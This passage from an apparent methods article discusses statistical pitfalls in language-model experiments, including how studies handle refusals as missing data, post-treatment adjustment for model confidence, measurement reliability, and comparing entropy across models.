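Lee bounds depend on the difference between the two refusal rates rather than their total. If both rates were 30%, the worst-case interval would be 60 points wide, but the Lee bounds would shrink to a single value because there would be nothing to trim. In the Job Corps data, for example, wages were missing for about 54% of people at week 90, but Lee estimated the effect at between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, he could statistically reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, while the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

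Lee bounds assume that a manipulation affects refusals in only one direction, which may not be true. A prompt that presents the user as a doctor could make a model more willing to answer medical questions but less willing to answer legal ones. The refusal rates could then be equal even though the model answered different questions in the two conditions, and the Lee bounds would give a single, wrong value. A researcher can check for this by running a sample of questions several times in both conditions and looking for refusals that moved in the unexpected direction. Lee could not do this, because each person could be observed either in the training programme or outside it, but not both.

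### What surveys of models have done

Surveys that ask language models about morals, politics or their own behaviour have treated refusals in very different ways. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. Some models declined to choose, so the researchers told the models not to reply that they couldn't answer. They asked about each scenario in six forms, varying the wording and the order of the actions, and excluded invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to one form, they set the probability of each action to 0.5.

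The 0.5 rule treats a refusal as indecision. If a model always chooses the first action in four forms and never gives a valid answer in the other two, its average probability for that action becomes 0.83 and its entropy 0.65 bits, although every choice it made was the same. In the scenarios with an obvious answer, the rule probably had little effect on most models' results, since fewer than 1% of their answers were invalid. But smaller models gave more invalid answers, and the smallest also appeared the most uncertain. Some of that uncertainty may come from the rule. Reporting each model's share of valid answers next to its entropy would make this visible.

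Many later studies removed the questions, models or simulated people that produced refusals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of Europeans, excluded from its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. The excluded questions included the two that people most often declined to answer, which asked for their position on the left–right scale (14.9% non-response) and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). Using the same questions for every model makes the comparison fair, but excluding these questions also removed some of the most sensitive topics.

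Removing models can also distort a comparison. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) tested predictions of how favourably Americans viewed the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Its plots leave out models that refused or gave answers the researchers couldn't interpret. That removed four models from the results for Kamala Harris and three from those for Donald Trump, because Claude 3 Haiku was missing only for Harris. A difference between the two candidates' averages could therefore come partly from the different sets of models.

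In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), a study of attitudes to abortion, models played women with various backgrounds and answered a questionnaire designed to measure stigma. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and it did so most often when the woman was young, less educated, more religious or not white. The missing data therefore came disproportionately from the groups whose experiences mattered most. The study counted a simulated woman as refused if at least one of three runs failed. If each run had an independent 20% chance of failing, this rule would class 49% of the women as refused, even though 80% of the runs had produced usable data.

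Ackerman excluded short-answer questions that the models declined to answer in the baseline test for his Delegate Game. The models' stated reason was usually a lack of knowledge. These may be the questions a model should be most likely to delegate, so removing them could make the relationship between uncertainty and delegation look weaker than it is.

Other studies keep refusals as a separate category. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged refusals without scoring them, and removed from its main set two veterinary questions that caused most of the refusals, leaving 18 questions. Overall, 4.3% of the trials were flagged as refusals. But 118 of the 121 flagged responses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the moral question and only declined to rate it on a numerical scale. Reporting only the flags would make Gemini look less willing to discuss these questions than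 it was.

Refusals in the same study changed with the date and the settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing the veterinary questions between two rounds of data collection. With reasoning turned off or set to low effort, it refused nearly all of them, but with a manually set reasoning budget it refused none in 480 trials. If researchers run one condition in March and another in May, a change at the provider could look like an effect of the manipulation. Researchers can avoid this by alternating the conditions within the same session and using the same settings for both.

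*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) breaks down missing responses by model and condition, and finds that different models opt out in response to different parts of a prompt. In the second of its four experiments, which tested how politicised scientific information affects opinions, only Gemini 2.0 Flash had a high rate of missing responses, which an average over all the models would have hidden.

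Refusal can also be a study's main subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examines how models describe political figures. It uses another language model to identify refusals and sorts them into three types. One type consists of replies that give some context but no useful answer, in wording too rare to count as a stock phrase.

Counting refusal words can give a result in the wrong direction. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) counted these words in open-ended replies and compared the counts with people's ratings of how guarded each model was. Models that used more refusal words tended to be rated as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), and he did not interpret the measure. For the questionnaire part of the study, Contreras set rules for excluding models before collecting any data. Every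 model refused less than 0.1% of the time, and 99.96% of about 258,000 responses were usable, so even worst-case assumptions about the missing answers would barely change the averages.

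## When does controlling for confidence give the wrong answer?

Dropping refused trials can distort a comparison because the manipulation affects which trials remain. Adjusting for confidence has the same problem if the researcher measures confidence after the manipulation. Even a measurement taken before the manipulation can fail as a control, for instance if it is noisy or barely varies between questions.

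### Measuring confidence after the manipulation

Suppose a hostile prompt makes a model less certain, and a less certain model changes its answers more easily. In the earlier regression example, the log-odds of a changed answer were 1 − *L*, where *L* is the log-odds of the original answer. If the hostile prompt lowers *L* from 2 to 1 and has no other effect, the model changes 50% of its answers instead of 27%. But if the researcher measures *L* under the hostile prompt and includes it in the regression, the coefficient for the prompt will be zero, even though the prompt caused the rise of 23 percentage points.

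*L* is a post-treatment variable here because the manipulation changed it. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) uses "overadjustment bias" to mean controlling for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a proxy that this variable influences. The confidence that the model states after the hostile prompt could be such a proxy, so using it instead of *L* doesn't solve the problem.

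The adjusted effect can have the wrong sign. In this example, the hostile prompt makes the model give way 10 percentage points more often on every kind of question and also raises its entropy on the medium ones.

| Questions | Gives way, polite | Gives way, hostile | Entropy, polite | Entropy, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 0% | 10% | Low | Low |
| 30 medium | 20% | 30% | Low | High |
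| 30 hard | 70% | 80% | High | High |

Among low-entropy trials, the model gives way 10% of the time in both conditions, because the medium questions fall in this group only when the prompt is polite. Among high-entropy trials, it gives way 70% of the time when the prompt is polite and 55% when it is hostile. The researcher would wrongly conclude that hostility has no effect on confident answers and makes uncertain ones more stable. Grouping the questions by baseline entropy, which here is their entropy under the polite prompt, gives the correct effect of 10 points in both groups.

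*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reports a similar reversal with real data. The researchers asked about 1,200 people whether they would vote to keep a Colorado judge in office. Telling some of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee lowered support by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then asked how conservative the judge seemed and calculated the distance between that rating and each person's ideology. Controlling for this distance reduced the effect to 0.057, which was not significant. Among people who felt close to her, the effect became positive, at 0.257. Trump's endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the treatment group than in the control group.

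Experimenters often make the mistake of controlling for a variable that the treatment may have affected. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental papers in three leading political science journals did this or dropped cases based on such a variable. They also warn against adjusting for a covariate just because it doesn't differ significantly between conditions. For example, a hostile prompt might raise entropy on half the questions and lower it by the same amount on the other half, leaving the average unchanged but changing which questions fall in each entropy band.

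If nobody recorded a baseline, adjusting for a post-treatment variable can sometimes be justified. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, considers studies without random assignment, where leaving such a variable out can also cause bias. He suggests that adjustment may be advisable if the variable is a plausible substitute for an important baseline measure that is missing. For example, a researcher with old conversation logs from a model that is no longer available might have only the entropy recorded after users' hostile messages. Rosenbaum recommends testing how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable. If the regression coefficient for hostility is 0.3 and each unit of *L* lowers the log-odds of giving way by 1, the total effect is 0.3 if hostility left *L* unchanged, 0.8 if it lowered *L*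 by 0.5 and 1.3 if it lowered *L* by 1. (This calculation assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both *L* and giving way.)

In a new experiment, the remedy is to measure confidence in a separate call without the manipulation. This avoids two problems that researchers who study people have to choose between. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that measuring a covariate before the treatment can influence how people respond to the treatment, while measuring it afterwards risks post-treatment bias.

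Asking for a rating earlier in the same conversation would be less safe. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes on the activations of eight models to track four emotional or motivational states, such as wellbeing and focus. They compared each model's state just after a rating question with its state just after the user's real next message. The two differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply caused an equally large shift. The study didn't measure confidence, but its results are a good reason to keep measurement questions out of the experimental conversation.

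The baseline score also has to be computed under the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang collected two answers to each question, one from a prompt that asked for a guess with a probability and one from a prompt that asked only for a short guess. The first prompt's answer scored 0.187 higher than the other when both were scored under that prompt, but almost the same when both were scored under the bare question. So if a researcher rescores a baseline answer under a hostile prompt, some of the apparent loss of confidence may come only from the change of prompt.

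### What mediation analysis has to assume

Researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the hostile prompt's effect passes through uncertainty. It uses confidence measured after the prompt to divide the total effect into an indirect part that passes through confidence and a direct part that doesn't. Simply adding confidence to a regression doesn't reliably separate the two.

Most methods assume sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first, which random assignment ensures, is that nothing unmeasured influences both a question's condition and the model's response. The second is that, among questions with the same condition and baseline covariates, nothing else influences both the model's confidence and whether it gives way. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because the researcher assigns the prompt and not the model's confidence.

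The example with easy, medium and hard questions violates the second part, because difficulty affects both entropy and whether the model gives way. An analysis that ignores difficulty would attribute the whole effect, or more, to uncertainty. But the rise in entropy apparently made no difference, since the medium questions, whose entropy rose, show the same 10-point increase as the easy and hard ones, whose entropy did not change.

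That comparison is possible because each question appears in both conditions. But it doesn't rule out other effects of the prompt, such as making the model both less certain and more deferential on the same questions.

Changing confidence directly gives stronger evidence than controlling for it, but the intervention must not affect the outcome except through confidence. Activation steering may not meet this condition. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, it may also have changed the model's readiness to abstain. Montgomery and colleagues suggest reporting how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

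### Noise in the confidence measure

Measurement error causes bias even when the baseline comes from a separate call. Let *C* be the model's true confidence on a question, or its true uncertainty if the measure is entropy, and let *X* be the measured value, which equals *C* plus random noise. The reliability of the measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between questions:

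$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{var}(C)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

Suppose two topics differ by Δ in average *C*, the outcome rises by β for each unit of *C*, and topic itself has no effect. The raw gap in the outcome is then βΔ. Noise increases the variance of *X* but not its covariance with the outcome, so the regression slope within each topic is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(Y,X)}{\operatorname{var}(X)} = \frac{\beta\operatorname{var}(C)}{\operatorname{var}(X)} = \lambda\beta$$

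The average noise is zero in both topics, so they still differ by Δ in average *X*. The adjustment therefore subtracts λβΔ from the raw gap and leaves

$$\beta\Delta-\lambda\beta\Delta=(1-\lambda)\,\beta\,\Delta$$

With a reliability of 0.6, a slope of 1 and a difference of 0.5, the raw gap is 0.5. The adjustment removes 0.3 and leaves 0.2, which looks like an effect of topic.

Adding questions doesn't help, because the estimate just gets closer to 0.2. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days and controlled for people's ratings of the heat instead of the recorded temperature. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths.

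They also calculated how often a test at the 5% level would report an effect when the control variable explains the whole relationship. The correlation in the table is between the control and each of the other two variables.

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

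Experiments on language models can easily include thousands of questions, so these large samples are realistic. In the table, the variable of interest is as noisy as the control, which makes false effects harder to detect. But in an experiment, the researcher knows exactly which topic or condition each question belongs to, so the false positive rate could be even higher than in the table.

Matching on a noisy score has the same defect. Suppose true entropy averages 0.3 nats in geography and 0.8 in medicine, and a researcher pairs a question from each topic, both with a measured entropy of 0.55. The geography question scored above its topic's average, partly by chance, so its expected true entropy is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.45. The medical question scored below its topic's average, so its expected true entropy is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.65. The measured scores are equal, but the true entropies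 differ by 0.2 nats on average, the same amount that regression leaves. A standardised difference based on the measured scores would not reveal this.

Random assignment avoids the bias in expectation because, apart from chance, the conditions then have the same average confidence before the manipulation and Δ is zero. Running every question in every condition makes Δ exactly zero. The problem therefore mainly affects comparisons between topics, datasets or other groups that the researcher can't assign.

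Noise can also make one internal state look like two. Suppose token probability and stated confidence each have a reliability of 0.6 and measure the same state, with independent errors and a slope of 1. On standardised scales, a regression that includes both gives each a coefficient of 0.375. Westfall and Yarkoni warn against concluding from such results that two measures reflect separate things. Their warning applies to Kumaran and colleagues' finding that token probability and stated confidence each improved the prediction of abstention. Ackerman's finding that surface signs of difficulty predicted delegation after he controlled for entropy could also be partly due to noise in the entropy measure.

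### Estimating reliability

To estimate reliability, a researcher can measure each question several times while changing things that shouldn't affect confidence, such as the wording, the order of the options and the run. Comparing the results shows how much variance each source adds. This is an invented example for questions within one topic:

| Source of variation in entropy | Variance |
|---|---|
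| Real differences between questions | 0.060 |
| Paraphrases | 0.020 |
| Option orders | 0.015 |
| Repeated runs | 0.005 |

The total is 0.100, so the reliability of a single measurement is 0.6. A researcher who only repeated identical prompts would estimate it at 0.95, because the effects of wording and option order would be counted as real differences between questions. This overestimate is especially likely with logprobs, since they hardly change between identical requests.

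A simpler method is to measure every question twice, with a different paraphrase and option order each time, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation estimates the reliability of one measurement. It has to be calculated within each topic, because a difference in average score between topics also raises it. If the two topics in the example differ by 0.5 on average, pooling them would give a correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

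Averaging over several versions makes the measure more reliable. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of *k* versions has a reliability of

$$\lambda_k = \frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

| Versions averaged | Reliability | False gap left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The versions should differ in wording and option order, since averaging identical requests removes only the smallest source of noise. The researcher also has to compute each version's entropy before averaging the entropies, because averaging the probabilities first gives a quantity that also includes disagreement between versions.

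Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the noise along with the effect. If each question has only one measurement, they suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. In the example, the corrected slope is the regression slope of 0.6 divided by the assumed reliability.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Remaining topic effect |
|---|---|---|
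| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | −0.10 |

The apparent topic effect disappears at a reliability of 0.6 and reverses below that, so the researcher can't claim this effect without evidence that the measure's reliability is above 0.6. The corrected estimate also has a larger standard error, because the researcher is less sure how much to subtract.

### Too little variation

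If a model is almost certain on nearly every question, a regression may not detect a relationship between entropy and behaviour, even a strong one. Suppose entropy and the outcome correlate at 0.50 in a varied set of questions. In another set with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, but a tenth of the spread in entropy, the correlation is 0.06. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,350 questions, compared with about 30 in the varied set. A non-significant effect of entropy would therefore be weak evidence that confidence doesn't matter.

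A narrow range also lowers reliability. In the example above, real differences between questions had a variance of 0.060 and noise had a variance of 0.040. If the real differences shrink to 0.010 and the noise stays the same, reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

Confidence can explain a difference between topics in that dataset only if it varies between questions, and it can vary enough to matter even when entropy is always near zero. With two options, a top probability of 0.99 gives an entropy of 0.056 nats and log-odds of 4.6, while 0.9999 gives 0.001 nats and log-odds of 9.2. An objection that lowers the log-odds by 6 would reverse the first answer but not the second.

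Log-odds can recover some of the variation in confidence if the researcher has precise logprobs. For models that reason before answering, entropy over repeated final answers serves the same purpose. The researcher can also run a pilot and add questions on which the model is less certain. A histogram of confidence and a confidence interval for the slope let readers judge whether the study could have detected a relationship.

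### Steps and steep curves

Conclusions after adjustment also depend on the shape of the curve the researcher fits, as *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre treatment variables* (2024) warns. In a simulation from that article, units with higher values of a baseline variable were more likely to receive a treatment and also had higher outcomes. The true effect was 0.5, but the estimate averaged 0.60 without adjustment. A straight-line adjustment was appropriate because the simulated relationship was a straight line.

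The relationship between confidence and changes of mind can be highly nonlinear, as in the earlier experiment, where changes of mind dropped steeply above a certain confidence. Suppose a model changes its mind 90% of the time when its baseline confidence is 0.55, but only 10% of the time when it is 0.75 or 0.95, whatever the topic.

| Baseline confidence | Gives way | Geography questions | Medical questions |
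|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90% | 0 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 50 | 0 |

The model changes its answer on 10% of the geography questions and 82% of the medical ones. A straight-line regression with the same slope for both topics only narrows this 72-point gap to 42 points, even though topic has no effect. The line is too shallow to follow the drop in answer changes between confidence levels of 0.55 and 0.75. In the matching example with twelve questions, a straight line made the model look 8 points less likely to change its medical answers, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

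Comparing the topics within each level of confidence, or fitting a flexible curve, gives the right answer at 0.75, the only level where both topics have questions.

A plot of the outcome against confidence may not show such a step, because noise moves some questions to the wrong side of the threshold and makes the drop look gradual. The researcher can control for confidence with a straight line, a flexible curve and narrow bands, and check whether the conclusion holds each time. The choice of method matters much less if the researcher assigned questions to conditions at random, because average confidence is about the same in each condition.

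### Comparing different models

The same entropy can mean different things in two models, partly because their tokenisers split text differently. Suppose two models give the answer "347" a probability of 0.6 and "348" a probability of 0.4, but one has a single token for each three-digit number and the other writes one digit at a time.

| Measure | One token per number | One token per digit |
|---|---|---|
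| Probability of "347" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First-token entropy in nats | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mean token entropy in nats | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Length-normalised log-probability of "347" | −0.51 | −0.17 |

Three of the four measures make the second model look more confident, although both models are equally uncertain. Computing the probability of each whole answer over the same set of permitted answers avoids this problem.

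Matching two models on entropy can mislead if post-training has changed how their confidence relates to their accuracy. One model might be right on 90% of the two-option questions where its top probability is 0.9, while a more heavily tuned model is right on only 75% of the questions where its own top probability is 0.9. Both have an entropy of 0.33 nats on these questions, so matching on entropy would include questions that are much harder for the second model.

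Such a mismatch can create a false difference. Suppose the models are equally uncertain on average, but measured entropy is 0.5 nats higher in one because of how its probabilities are scaled. With a slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, the adjustment subtracts 0.3 from a true difference of zero. A more reliable measure makes the error worse, because the adjustment then subtracts almost the full 0.5.

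Changing the prompt can also affect measured confidence differently in different models. In Kim and Kang's multiple-choice tests, switching from the bare question to the prompt that asked for a probability changed the calibration error of Qwen3.5-9B's token score by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other. For the other four models, the change was at most 0.057. Using the same prompt for every model therefore doesn't guarantee comparable scores.

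Calibrating each model separately, on the same questions and with the experiment's prompt, makes equal scores correspond more closely to equal chances of being right. The models may still act differently at the same calibrated confidence, as Gemma and DeepSeek did when they could abstain. It is safer to measure the effect of the manipulation within each model and then compare the effects, because this avoids treating a score of 0.9 from one model as equal to 0.9 from another.

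### When an imperfect covariate still helps

Defenders of adjustment can reply that a poor measure of confidence is better than none, because it makes estimates more precise and tests a rival explanation. The argument about precision holds when the researcher assigns questions to conditions at random and measures confidence at baseline. If true confidence correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, adjusting for it perfectly would reduce the standard error by 29%. Adjusting for a measure with a reliability of 0.6 would reduce it by 16%, which is equivalent to having about 40% more questions.

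The covariate must be measured before the manipulation, even if it is included only to improve precision. *The consequences of controlling for a post-treatment variable* (Vanhove, 2021) gives the example of a study of French conversation lessons in which researchers use a vocabulary test to reduce noise. If learners take the test after the lessons, the lessons may have changed their scores, and controlling for those scores may do more harm than good. In a within-item design, adding baseline confidence doesn't make the estimated average effect more precise, because comparing each question with itself already removes stable differences between questions.

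In logistic regression, adding a confidence measure that predicts the outcome well usually moves the manipulation's coefficient away from zero, even under random assignment. The coefficient moves because it now measures the effect among questions with equal confidence, so the change doesn't mean that the adjustment removed a bias. Researchers can avoid this confusion by comparing average predicted rates with and without the covariate.

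Testing a rival explanation is harder, because noise in the confidence measure always leaves some of the influence of confidence in the result. But if the noise is random and the relationship between confidence and the outcome is close to a straight line, the researcher can estimate how much remains. Adjustment removes a fraction λ of the influence, where λ is the measure's reliability, and leaves a fraction 1 − λ. The remaining influence is therefore (1 − λ)/λ times the amount removed, which is two thirds of that amount when the reliability is 0.6.

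| Raw gap between topics | Gap after adjustment | Amount removed | Further amount due to confidence | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 24 points | 6 points | 4 points | 20 points |
| 30 points | 12 points | 18 points | 12 points | 0 |

In the first row, confidence explains only a third of the gap even after this correction, so something else must explain the rest. In the second row, noise in the confidence measure explains the entire adjusted gap of 12 points, even though that gap might be highly significant in a large sample.
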